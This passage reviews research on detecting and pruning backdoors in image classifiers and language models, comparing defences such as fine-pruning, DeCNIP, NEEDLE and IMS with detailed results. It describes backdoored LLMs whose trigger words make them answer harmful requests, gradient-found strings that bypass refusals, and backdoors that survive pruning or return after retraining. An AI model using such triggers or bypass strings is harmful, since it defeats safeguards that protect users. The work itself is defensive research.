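*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) reports a broad test with 16 defences and 288 combinations of attack, dataset, architecture and poisoning rate. Repeating these with different amounts and samples of clean data made 122,236 experiments in total. None of the newer pruning methods clearly improved on the median results of fine-pruning, which dates from 2018. Fine-pruning and several others had a low median attack success rate but failed badly in a substantial minority of cases. Results varied widely even for BadNets, the simplest attack.

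In Xu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, fine-pruning was the worst of four pruning methods. They had expected this because fine-pruning ranks neurons much as ordinary compression does. The networks may partly explain the difference, since their main comparison used one architecture and one dataset, while the broader test used four architectures and three datasets. In the broader test, adversarial neuron pruning left more of the attack intact on one architecture, and channel Lipschitzness pruning reduced ordinary accuracy much more on another. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* concludes that no sign these defences look for is common to all backdoors. A ranking that relies on such a sign can therefore fail on a new network even if the backdoor depends on few neurons.

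Two of the attacks that Xu and colleagues tested, Narcissus and Adap-Blend, kept success rates above 60% against three of the four pruning methods. Most fine-tuning defences were much more effective against both. Fine-tuning doesn't require choosing which neurons to delete, so poor rankings may partly explain why pruning did worse.

A poor ranking explains less about why a backdoor survives pruning if the backdoor also resists fine-tuning. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) introduces a pruning method that comes closer to the best fine-tuning defences, but four attacks remained difficult for both approaches. One was Blended, which Li and colleagues removed from a ResNet-18 by deleting only 28 neurons. The type of attack therefore does not reliably predict how many neurons a network uses for its backdoor.

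## Locating and pruning backdoors in large language models

Two studies from July 2026 pruned backdoored language models, with very different results. In one, removing half of a model's attention heads or layers of neurons weakened the backdoors but left some working. In the other, weakening about 0.1% of the neurons almost eliminated the backdoors. Only the second study chose neurons by how they responded to a trigger, which probably explains much of the difference. But research on how triggers work inside models shows that a component can respond strongly to a trigger and still have almost no influence on what the model does next.

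### Removing half of a model

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In some, a trigger such as the word "pls" makes the model answer harmful requests it normally refuses. In others, the trigger makes it write in a strongly negative tone. The researchers expected pruning to damage backdoors more than general ability. They reasoned that training on varied text gives a model many routes to each general skill, while a short round of fine-tuning might put a backdoor in one small circuit.

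They removed 10%, 50% or 90% of each model using five methods. Two removed attention heads or layers of neurons, two removed the smallest individual weights, and one removed weights at random. None targeted the backdoor. The table gives approximate results at 50% removal, with general ability measured by MMLU.

| Backdoor | What they removed | Attack success | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Nothing | 21% | 58% |
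| Refusal | Attention heads | 10% | 43–45% |
| Refusal | Layers of neurons | 7% | 43–45% |
| Refusal | Smallest weights across the model | 2% | 30% |
| Sentiment | Nothing | 46% | 58% |
| Sentiment | Heads or layers of neurons | 26% | 44% |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the refusal backdoor uses a sparser circuit than general knowledge does, since the models kept about 75% of their MMLU score while attack success fell by half or more. However, MMLU questions have four options, so guessing earns 25%. With the correction for chance that Dhoka and colleagues use, the models kept only 55–61% of their ability. They kept 48% of the refusal backdoor after losing attention heads and 33% after losing layers of neurons, so only the neuron result shows a clear difference. The models kept almost the same share of the sentiment backdoor (57%) as of their ability (58%).

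The refusal result has another weakness. An attack counts as successful only if the model carries out the harmful request. It may therefore fail because the model is too badly damaged to write a usable answer, even if the trigger still stops it from refusing. Some of the original 21% may also have been unrelated to the trigger, since two of the models with the strongest refusal backdoors answered 23% and 45% of harmful requests without it.

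At 90% pruning, the sentiment backdoor's success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU scores fell to 24%, no better than guessing. Hughes and colleagues take this to mean that the backdoor persisted and sometimes grew stronger. But another language model classified whether each answer was strongly negative, and it may have mislabelled broken text as such. Testing the pruned models without the trigger would help settle this, but the paper reports no such test. Heavily pruned image classifiers produced a similar false rise when they gave every image the attacker's label.

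### Weakening a tenth of a per cent of the neurons

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) developed a targeted method called DeCNIP. All four attacks they tested make a model answer harmful requests when its input contains a trigger. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so DeCNIP first searches for a string that has the same effect. It starts with three exclamation marks and uses gradients to choose candidate replacement tokens, keeping those that make the model's output on harmful requests most like its output on harmless ones.

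The strings that DeCNIP's search finds are mostly gibberish and have little or no connection to the real triggers, but they work about as well. In Llama-2-7B, they succeeded 80.3% of the time on average, compared with 82.4% for the originals. They may not be recovered triggers. Hughes and colleagues tried three gradient-based searches on their own models, which found general-purpose strings that bypass refusals but never the planted trigger. DeCNIP's search also has an unrealistic advantage, because it keeps a string only if its success rate exceeds 90% of the original trigger's, and a real defender wouldn't know the original trigger's success rate.

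DeCNIP then looks for neurons that respond to the string. For each neuron, let A_trig be its average activation on harmful requests with the string. Let A_normal be the midpoint between its averages on harmless requests and on harmful requests without the string. If both values are positive, DeCNIP selects the neuron when

A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > λ

The threshold η is between 1 and 1.5, and λ is 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the model. In two of the three weight matrices in each layer of neurons, DeCNIP also selects a neuron if its activation changes sign and moves by more than η.

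This score is close to the trigger-activated change, but its baseline mixes harmful and harmless requests. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 on harmless requests and 6 on harmful ones, and the trigger has no effect on it. Then A_normal is 4 and A_trig is 6. The difference is 2 and the ratio is 0.5, which is enough for the neuron to be selected in most of the models. The rule can therefore pick neurons that respond to harmful content rather than to the trigger.

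Finally, DeCNIP multiplies the selected neurons' weights by 0.1. It works through the layers in order and measures each one in the partly modified model, so earlier changes affect later selections. The first column of results below is an average over five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The second is the share of programming problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved.

| Defence | Attack success, five models | Programming score, Llama-3.1-8B |
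|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 49.0% |
| General-purpose pruning | 29.9% | 2.2% |
| Gradient-based head pruning | 31.1% | 12.4% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 22.6% | 30.9% |
| DeCNIP | 2.9% | 47.6% |

DeCNIP changed between 0.04% and 0.13% of the neurons, depending on the model and attack. The attackers' original triggers then succeeded only 2.5% of the time, so the method worked against both these triggers and the strings it had found. Li, Han and colleagues report an average relative reduction in attack success of over 95%, but the reduction was 89% for Llama-2-7B and 85% for Gemma-2-9B. In a sixth model, with 70 billion parameters, attack success fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. The figures for two models differ between the paper's summary and its detailed results, and using the detailed figures would raise the average attack success after DeCNIP from 2.9% to 3.3%.

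### Weakening is not deletion

Although its name includes the word "pruning", DeCNIP leaves the selected neurons in place at a tenth of their strength. Li, Han and colleagues also tried other strengths, including zero, which is true deletion. These are their results for one of the four attacks:

| Weights multiplied by | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: programming | Qwen3-8B: attack success | Qwen3-8B: programming |
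|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 86.5% | 48.9% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 15.3% | 48.8% | 68.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 48.5% | 41.7% | 79.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 47.9% | 4.7% | 79.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Deleting about 0.1% of the neurons removed the backdoor but left both models almost unable to program. The selected neurons probably include some of the shared machinery that Qin and colleagues found, since DeCNIP also tends to select neurons with very large activations.

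The method works because the backdoor needs a stronger signal from these neurons than programming does. In Llama, halving the weights stopped most of the attacks, and the model could still program after a tenfold reduction. Qwen's backdoor was more persistent, and only the tenfold reduction nearly eliminated it without ruining the model. These backdoors therefore depend on a very small set of neurons, but deleting that set would make the model unusable. The paper doesn't report the effect of weakening the same number of other highly active neurons, so it is hard to say how much of the success comes from DeCNIP's choice of neurons.

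### Why both results can be right

The two studies have consistent results on generic pruning. When Li, Han and colleagues applied a general-purpose compression method to their own models, the attacks still succeeded 29.9% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B lost nearly all of its programming ability. DeCNIP did far better on the same models. Pruning without regard to the trigger is therefore a poor test of how many neurons a backdoor needs, for the same reason that random deletion is.

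DeCNIP was tested only against attacks on refusal, whereas the backdoor in *ToxScreen* affects sentiment. DeCNIP's search looks for strings that make a model treat harmful requests as harmless, so finding a trigger for negative sentiment would need a different search. Nobody has shown that the sentiment backdoor depends on a few neurons, but the results of generic pruning don't rule this out.

The measures of retained ability also differ. A model that solves programming problems after a defence has clearly kept a demanding skill, while an MMLU score of 44% partly reflects guessing. Because DeCNIP weakens neurons without deleting them, its results don't show that pruning could work as well.

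### Pruning attention heads

An earlier paper, *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025), compared six ways of choosing which attention heads to prune when the defender doesn't know the trigger. The tests used BERT, an older and smaller language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. An unusual sentence structure triggered one backdoor, and text in the style of the Bible or poetry triggered the other. Both backdoors made BERT classify negative reviews as positive.

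Most of the methods rank heads by a measure of importance or variability and remove the lowest-ranked ones. They generally stop when accuracy on clean reviews drops below 85%, and the researchers then fine-tune the pruned model. Fine-pruning for image classifiers follows the same reasoning but removes neurons instead of heads. The table gives the share of triggered negative reviews that the model still classified as positive.

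| Method | Sentence-structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Lowest gradients | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Lowest gradients, with penalties on weight size | 33.6% | 31.6% |
| Lowest variance, with more pruning in later layers | 37.4% | 33.0% |
| Random heads, several pruned models combined | 37.5% | 32.3% |
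| Heads chosen by reinforcement learning | 35.5% | 28.1% |
| Lowest uncertainty | 37.4% | 29.5% |

The best pruning method improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 10 points for one trigger and 7 for the other. But raising the learning rate did nearly as well, and its results varied by almost 4 points between runs, so the differences may be noise. Against the sentence-structure trigger, choosing heads at random did about as well as using two of the rankings. These rankings measure only what happens on clean text, so they may have found few of the heads that mattered to the backdoor.

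Gradient-based head pruning didn't do well on larger models either. In the DeCNIP comparison, attacks still succeeded 31.1% of the time after this pruning, and Llama-3.1-8B lost three-quarters of its programming score.

Some backdoors depend heavily on individual attention heads. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), researchers made single heads in a backdoored Qwen2.5-7B model attend equally to all earlier positions, so that the heads still passed information along but no longer gave some words more weight than others. Doing this to one head in a critical layer reduced attack success by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. A defender whose ranking identified the right head might greatly weaken such a backdoor by removing it.

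### Triggers that use ordinary language heads

The most detailed studies of where a trigger acts use Gaperon, a family of English and French models. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training, the main stage of training on large amounts of text. Three Latin words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and three others make it continue in German.

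Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, investigated whether the triggers have their own attention heads. They gave the models English text followed by a fake Latin trigger, then replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger. A head ranked high if the replacement made the first word of the French or German continuation much more likely. To find the heads that models ordinarily use to choose a language, they repeated the test without triggers, taking the average outputs from text already in French or German.

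The two top-ten lists shared three to six heads, depending on the language and model size. In the model with 8 billion parameters, they shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random lists of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share only about 0.1 on average. The triggers seem to work largely by activating heads the model already uses to choose its output language. Lasnier and colleagues warn that pruning those heads could therefore harm the model's ordinary French and German.

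Ablating the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is almost a default for these models because their training data contained so much of it. The French heads also fit the pattern of an OR gate, which ablation often fails to reveal. The test may have missed some damage because it measured predictions across the whole continuation, and once a few French words have appeared, the model can predict French text without the trigger.

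Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. They disabled the trigger by replacing its tokens with random noise, restored one component's normal output and measured

recovery = (D_restored − D_disabled) / (D_normal − D_disabled)

where D is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones.

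| Component restored | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Strongest single head in layers 3–6 | About 3% |
| Ten strongest heads in those layers, in total | 20–25% |
| All attention in layer 17 | 22% |
| Neurons in the final layer | 62% |

In Gaperon, early heads gather information about the three Latin words into the last position of the prompt. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the final layer of neurons turns it into French words. The early stage, which recognises the trigger, is the most spread out. Studies of self-repair might suggest roughly the reverse, since the backup heads in GPT-2 small were near the end of the model.

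The 3% figure doesn't show that each early head is dispensable. A head that reads only one of the three words may do little when restored alone, just as restoring one needed input to an AND gate has no effect while the others are missing. The researchers also measured individual heads only in layers 3 to 6, while the heads shared with ordinary language include some in layers 27 and 30.

The final layer of neurons is a poor target because it processes the trigger's signal in the same way as an ordinary signal to write French. Kulumba and colleagues could stop the trigger completely by corrupting the last position at any layer, but this damaged the model's other abilities. The backdoor therefore depends on points in the model that those abilities also need.

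### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for a narrower target with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. If x is the list of activations at one position, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σ hⱼdⱼ

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and hⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. The vector b is the same for every input. Training pushes the autoencoder to reproduce x accurately while keeping almost all the hⱼ at zero. Gaperon's residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, and the autoencoders for the 8-billion-parameter model had 32,768 or 131,072 features. Some were trained with a target average of one active feature per token. A feature can involve many neurons, each of which can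 take part in many other features.

The researchers first looked for features that detect the trigger. They compared prompts containing it with ordinary translation requests and with general training text, so that a feature for French or for translation wouldn't be mistaken for a trigger feature. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector and is high only if the feature is active on nearly all triggered prompts and on very little else.

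They then tested whether the features control the behaviour. They replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's version, set up to ten of the best-scoring features to zero and counted how often the model still switched language. These results come from individual autoencoders at layer 15:

| Language | Activations studied | Best F1 | Switches before ablation | Switches after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
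| French | Attention | 1.000 | 97% | 100% |
| French | Neurons | 1.000 | 100% | 98% |
| French | Residual stream | 0.999 | 82% | 3% |
| German | Attention | 1.000 | 93% | 96% |
| German | Neurons | 1.000 | 94% | 90% |
| German | Residual stream | 0.999 | 92% | 0% |

Ablating the residual features almost eliminated the behaviour, while ablating the attention and neuron features hardly changed it, even though their F1 scores were at least as high. A component that detects a trigger well therefore does not necessarily have much control over the behaviour that follows.

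The structure of a transformer explains much of why pruning a backdoor's top-ranked neurons can fail to remove it. By layer 15, the residual stream already contains the trigger's signal. A feature in layer 15's neurons may respond perfectly to that signal but add very little to it, so deleting the feature leaves the signal in the stream, where all later layers can still read it. Removing the signal from the stream itself also removes what every earlier layer contributed to it.

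The residual ablation may have removed more than the trigger's signal, though. If only one feature is active at a position, setting it to zero leaves only the constant b, which is close to corrupting the whole position. The models still continued in English 89% of the time after the French ablation and 97% after the German one, so they weren't entirely broken. But writing recognisable English is a much easier test than solving programming problems.

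Adding the direction of a single residual feature to English prompts without a trigger made the model switch to French up to 89% of the time. The same kind of test never produced German, even though ablation had completely stopped the German trigger from working, which shows that a feature can be necessary for a behaviour without being enough to cause it.

Gradient-based rankings can also mislead. In the final layer's residual stream, three features scored highly on activation times gradient, each ranking in the top 20 on 68% to 92% of prompts. Ablating all three changed the rate of French from 71% to 77%, and adding any one of them produced French at most 3% of the time. Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect an output language that has already been determined.

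DeCNIP also chooses neurons by their response to a trigger, yet it works. One likely reason is that it weakens strong responders in every layer, whereas the Gaperon test ablated up to ten features at a single layer. A set containing nearly every strong responder probably includes the neurons that control the behaviour, along with many that don't. This would also help to explain why deleting the whole set does so much harm.

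### One direction, many neurons

A backdoor can have a simple structure and still be spread across a whole layer. Suppose its signal lies along a single direction in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, with equal magnitude in every dimension. Deleting the top-ranked 5% of dimensions would leave 95% of the signal along that direction, whatever the ranking method. Removing the direction itself would eliminate the whole signal.

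Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found that one direction largely captures the backdoors they studied. Their method, NEEDLE, requires the defender to know the trigger. At each layer, it takes the average activation on triggered responses minus the average on ordinary ones, removes the part that points along the ordinary average and scales the result to length 1. This gives the backdoor direction b. The simplest edit would change a layer's output weights W to

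W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

after which the layer can't write anything to the stream along b. Every neuron remains, but each loses its contribution to that one direction.

This simple edit has a cost. In a backdoored Qwen model, the backdoor direction overlapped with directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests, and removing it made the model more likely to answer them even without a trigger. NEEDLE therefore finds four refusal directions and calculates u, the part of b that lies outside them. It then uses

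W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

which still stops the layer from writing along b but leaves its output along the four refusal directions unchanged. Edits to earlier layers can still alter refusal indirectly, so NEEDLE also adjusts each layer to correct for this. It had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences that Kim and colleagues compared, and changed the models' responses to ordinary prompts the least. Protecting only the main refusal direction would have missed most of the overlap, which lay in the other three.

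## How to test and strengthen a pruning defence

A researcher can test a pruning defence more thoroughly than a defender can, because the researcher plants the backdoor and knows the trigger. Before using a defence on a suspicious network, a defender could therefore try it on similar networks that they have backdoored themselves. Success in these tests doesn't guarantee that the defence will work on the suspicious network, but the tests can reveal why a defence fails.

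### Attack success and accuracy at every step

A reviewer should record attack success and clean accuracy after each small batch of deletions and plot both against the number of neurons deleted, because a single result depends on where the defender stopped. In Wu and Wang's tests against the Blend attack, some of the longer deletion lists left attack success higher than shorter ones.

The plot also needs a baseline from several random deletions that remove the same number of neurons from each layer as the ranked deletion. Wu and Wang's results varied greatly by layer, so a ranking that merely favours early layers could beat random deletion that ignores layers, without identifying the right neurons.

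Another useful check is to change only the ranking and leave the rest of the defence alone. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, did this with fine-pruning. They trained a copy of the network to get clean images wrong and scored each neuron by how far its weights moved:

weight change = Σ |weight after − weight before|, summed over the neuron's weights

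Ranking neurons by this score instead of average activation reduced attack success further for most of the eight attacks tested, with little effect on clean accuracy. Both versions included fine-tuning, so the improvement probably came from the ranking.

### Pruning by the true response to the trigger

When the trigger is known, the reviewer can also rank neurons by their true trigger-activated change and prune the top ones. Suppose four networks each have 1,000 neurons, 94% clean accuracy and a backdoor that always works. The reviewer tests three ways of choosing 50 neurons to delete from each network. These invented results show attack success followed by clean accuracy.

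| Network | Defender's ranking | Random | True trigger-activated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3%, 92% | 99%, 91% | 2%, 92% |
| B | 98%, 93% | 99%, 91% | 2%, 92% |
| C | 97%, 93% | 99%, 91% | 94%, 91% |
| D | 98%, 93% | 99%, 91% | 4%, 58% |

The defence works on network A. It fails in almost the same way on B, C and D, but the last column shows how they differ. In B, the problem is the ranking, since deleting a different 50 neurons removes the backdoor with little loss of ordinary performance. In D, the neurons that respond most to the trigger also contribute heavily to ordinary performance, so weakening them might work better than deleting them.

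The backdoor in C may be spread over many neurons, or the ranking may have picked neurons that respond strongly to the trigger without influencing the output, as some of the Gaperon features did. To check for the second possibility, the reviewer should also rank neurons by how much deleting each one helps the network label triggered images correctly. If pruning by that ranking fails too, and attack success declines only gradually over several hundred deletions, the backdoor is probably spread out.

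Lin and colleagues tested their own ranking and four older ones by counting how many top-ranked neurons each shared with a ranking by the true trigger-activated change. Theirs shared the most at every list length they tried. These counts need a baseline, because two unrelated rankings that each pick 20% of the neurons will share about a fifth of their picks by chance.

### Backups and replacement values

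To check for backups, the reviewer should rank the neurons again after each batch of deletions and delete suspicious groups both separately and together. Conditional co-ablation can suggest which neurons to add to a group.

It also helps to ablate a neuron in two ways, by setting it to zero and by setting it to its average activation on clean inputs. Suppose a neuron averages 3 on clean inputs and 8 on triggered ones. Setting it to zero removes the trigger's extra 5, but also the usual 3, which later layers may depend on. Setting it to 3 removes only the extra 5. If clean accuracy falls with zeros but not with averages, the defender can prune the neuron and add its usual contribution to the next layer's biases. If accuracy falls both ways, the network depends on how the neuron's activation varies, as Llama did with its keystone neurons. The average should come from clean inputs only, because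 including triggered ones would add a constant push towards the attacker's label.

### What the attack success rate leaves out

A defence should restore the right answers on triggered inputs, and a low attack success rate doesn't show that it has. One researcher showed this by repeating a published experiment on two chat models. The backdoor made them answer any prompt containing "Current Year: 2024" with a fixed sentence that apologised and refused. Deleting 32 attention heads from Llama-2-7B-Chat reduced the share of triggered prompts that produced this exact sentence from almost 100% to about 65%. But most of the other answers were refusals in slightly different words, and attack success was still about 99% when the researcher counted every refusal.

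The researcher also tried subtracting a backdoor direction from the models' activations. Another language model graded the answers as good, strange, wrong or refused, and was right on about 95% of the 280 answers the researcher checked by hand. The share of the backdoor's effect that remained was

1 − (good answers after the defence) / (good answers expected without the trigger)

In the Llama model, at most 30.5% of answers were good, against an expected 65.6%, so 54% of the effect remained. On the exact-sentence measure, the effect had appeared to fall by 95%. In a Qwen model, 72% of the effect remained after an apparent reduction of 75%. The best layer also differed between the two measures. In Llama, subtracting the direction at layer 20 gave the lowest attack success, but subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

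*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* uses a similar measure for image classifiers:

unrecovered share = 1 − (accuracy on triggered images after the defence) / (clean accuracy before it)

Accuracy here means giving the image's true label. In one set of tests, a fine-tuning defence called SAU reduced median attack success to 2.3%, but the median unrecovered share was 37.1%. The networks mostly stopped choosing the attacker's label but often chose another wrong one.

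A defence can also nearly eliminate successful attacks while badly damaging the model's performance on ordinary inputs. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, tested older defences on models that describe images or answer questions about them. In one case, adversarial neuron pruning cut attack success from 99.2% to 0.2%, but the model's score on ordinary questions fell from 66.4% to 18.0%.

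Even clean accuracy can hide damage, because it is an average. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) points out that this average doesn't show how much accuracy each class keeps. In a test with ten equally common classes, one class could fall from 95% to 55% and lower the average by only 4 points.

### Whether the backdoor returns

A network can have a low attack success rate after pruning and still relearn the backdoor unusually fast. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained defended image classifiers for five passes through 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. Networks treated with adversarial neuron pruning regained about 82% attack success on average. Attack success stayed low in clean networks after the same retraining, so the pruned networks must have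 kept something that made the backdoor easy to relearn.

Networks that Min and colleagues had fine-tuned on real triggered images with correct labels also resisted. In one group, attack success rose only from 1.3% to 2.2%. They treat this as a standard for thorough removal. However, such training also teaches a network to ignore the trigger, so the clean networks are a better guide to how a network with no trace of the backdoor would behave.

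To see how far each defence had moved a network from its backdoored state, they mixed the two sets of weights:

mixed weights = (1 − t) × backdoored weights + t × defended weights

With most defences, attack success exceeded 20% once t fell below a half, but with fine-tuning on the real trigger it was still no more than 2% at that point. Min and colleagues then built a defence called PAM, which pushes the weights further from the backdoored network by computing each training update at a point slightly closer to it. PAM uses reconstructed triggers, and attack success on the same group of networks averaged only 4.6% after relearning. A later comparison, *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), found that only PAM and the paper's own method resisted relearning, and that PAM failed against some attacks, including Narcissus.

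Relearning is also a problem for defences other than pruning. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that almost every defence it tested made the same backdoor easier to plant again. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), researchers removed a language model's backdoor by deleting directions from the weights, much as NEEDLE does. One pass through five poisoned examples then raised attack success from 0% to 100%, while models that had never had the backdoor stayed at 0% after the same pass.

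Yang, Zhou and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In their vision-language models, the backdoor depended on a few directions in the weight changes made by fine-tuning, and removing those directions reduced attack success to almost zero. The older defences left at least 93% of the weight change along these directions in place, even though one of them, fine-pruning, had reduced one attack's success rate from 99.4% to 0.6%. A defence may therefore stop a backdoor from working while leaving most of the weight change behind it in place.

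Ordinary abilities can also return after pruning. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes small language models whose most important neurons for recognising names of people, places and the like were pruned. One model almost regained its original score after two passes of retraining, and matched or exceeded it after eight. The ability had moved to other neurons in earlier layers. But that retraining included examples of the task, whereas a defender's clean data contain no examples of the trigger.

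A relearning test should retrain the pruned network on a few triggered examples and record attack success after every pass over them. It needs two controls, a clean network and a clean network pruned in the same way. The second matters because pruning might make any new trigger easier to learn, even in a network that never had a backdoor.

### Invertible pruning masks

Most pruning defences look only for neurons to remove. The method in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, called IMS, also checks what the removed neurons can do by themselves. It learns two numbers between 0 and 1 for each channel, a mask value a and a selection value s, and uses them to build two versions of the network:

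mask = σ(k(a − 0.5)) + s · σ(k(0.5 − a))

inverse mask = σ(k(0.5 − a)) + s · σ(k(a − 0.5))

σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1, and k, set to 20, makes the step steep. Each channel's output is multiplied by its mask value in one version and its inverse mask value in the other.

| a | s | Mask | Inverse mask | Role of the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Needed for the ordinary task |
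| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Suspected of serving the backdoor |
| Any | 1 | 1 | 1 | Shared by both versions |

IMS needs the shared channels because without them it would have to split the network into two separate parts that both still worked. A penalty keeps the number of selected channels small, and in the tests IMS selected about 0.2% to 13% of the channels.

IMS learns the masks in three steps:

1. Using clean images, it adjusts the masks until the masked network gives the original answers and the inverse network doesn't.
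2. It changes each clean image until the full network gives a new answer and the inverse network gives the same one. The inverse network lacks the channels that only the ordinary task needs, so the change has to work through the others, including any backdoor channels. The altered images serve as substitutes for triggered ones.
3. It adjusts the masks so that the masked network gives the altered images their original labels, then repeats the second step with the new masks.

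The researchers tested IMS on 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate. The table gives median results with 2 and with 100 clean images per class. "Accuracy lost" is the drop in clean accuracy as a percentage of its original value.

| Defence | Images per class | Attack success | Accuracy lost | Unrecovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 2 | 29.5% | 3.2% | 66.5% |
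| Adversarial neuron pruning | 2 | 51.4% | 0.0% | 65.8% |
| IMS | 2 | 5.6% | 17.3% | 38.9% |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 2 | 4.6% | 19.0% | 55.3% |
| Fine-pruning | 100 | 12.4% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 100 | 16.7% | 0.0% | 56.9% |
| IMS | 100 | 4.2% | 6.5% | 21.2% |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 100 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 15.5% |

IMS removed much more of the attack than the older pruning methods, but it also reduced ordinary accuracy more. It restored more of the correct labels than fine-tuning when there was very little data, which was its clearest advantage. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM did better on all three measures.

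The medians also hide some failures. On larger photographs from a subset of ImageNet, a BadNets backdoor kept a median attack success of 63% with the largest amount of clean data and about 90% with less. The paper nevertheless describes these results as close to those on the other datasets. IMS can also be sensitive to its settings. In one test on traffic signs, increasing the penalty weight from 10 to 15 raised attack success from 1.1% to 52.1%. The loss of accuracy grew only from 4.7% to 5.6%, so a defender without the trigger would probably not have noticed the failure.

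The researchers also tested whether an attacker could reactivate the backdoor by querying the defended network and adjusting each triggered image. Attack success was below 50% in only four of ten cases and averaged about 60%, about the same as against FT-SAM. They report no comparison with clean networks, so some adjusted images might have fooled any network. Min and colleagues had this problem with a similar attack, and had to add a penalty to stop it from working on clean networks.

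### Zeroing the most-changed weights

Lin and colleagues use their weight-change ranking in a defence that deletes parts of neurons. They select the 15% of neurons whose weights moved furthest, then set to zero the 70% of those neurons' weights that changed most. Fine-tuning can later give these weights new values. To stop it from rebuilding the backdoor, they add a penalty on large gradients:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × size of the ordinary loss's gradient

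In one test, researchers zeroed parts of the network until attack success was almost zero. Only someone with the trigger could identify this stopping point. Zeroing whole neurons lowered clean accuracy by 17 to 22 points, while zeroing only the most-changed weights lowered it by 10 or 11. Many of the highest-ranked neurons therefore seem to contain weights that the ordinary task needs.

They also tested the stages separately on four attacks. LF adds a smooth pattern to the image, and SSBA gives each image its own nearly invisible trigger. The table gives attack success rates.

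| Attack | Fine-tuning only | Zeroing only | Zeroing, then plain fine-tuning | Zeroing, then fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.5% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Blend | 96.1% | 0.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| LF | 78.4% | 0.0% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| SSBA | 74.8% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% |

Fine-tuning alone was enough against BadNets but hardly affected Blend. For the last three attacks, zeroing the weights first accounted for most of the improvement. Plain fine-tuning then slightly restored each backdoor, even though it used only clean images. The penalty limited this effect. Fine-tuning was still necessary because it raised clean accuracy from 81–83% to about 91%.

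### Pruning as one step in retraining

Two defences from 2026 use more elaborate retraining. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, first identify the attacker's label. They train a copy of the network to get clean images wrong and see which label it then favours. They retrain the original network so that, on clean images of every other class, the suspected label scores at least 3 points below the best alternative. If c is the suspected label, the main penalty is

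max(0, score of c − highest other score + 3)

If c scores 2 and the best alternative scores 4, the gap is 2 and the penalty is 1. A trigger now has to raise c's score much further to change the answer. The defence then prunes the final-layer inputs whose connections to c changed most, and fine-tunes the rest. The main comparison of components varies the training losses but keeps the pruning step, so it doesn't show how much the pruning contributes.

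They also tested the defence on a backdoor that pruning switches on. The attacker trains the network so that the backdoor works only in the part that remains after ordinary compression. The attack succeeded 0.4% of the time before pruning and 99.99% of the time after half of the network was pruned. The defence reduced the latter rate to 1.5%. A reviewer should therefore test the exact network that people will use, after all compression, even if an earlier version seemed safe.

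*CL-Guard* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) chooses which neurons to keep instead of which to delete. It scores each neuron's contribution to the right answer on clean images and keeps the 60% that best preserve accuracy. It trains the network with the rest switched off, then gradually restores useful weights while two versions of the network learn from each other. The selection matters, because choosing the neurons at random left more of the backdoor and recovered less accuracy.

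The table compares average results on CIFAR-10. The percentages of clean data are shares of the full dataset available for training.

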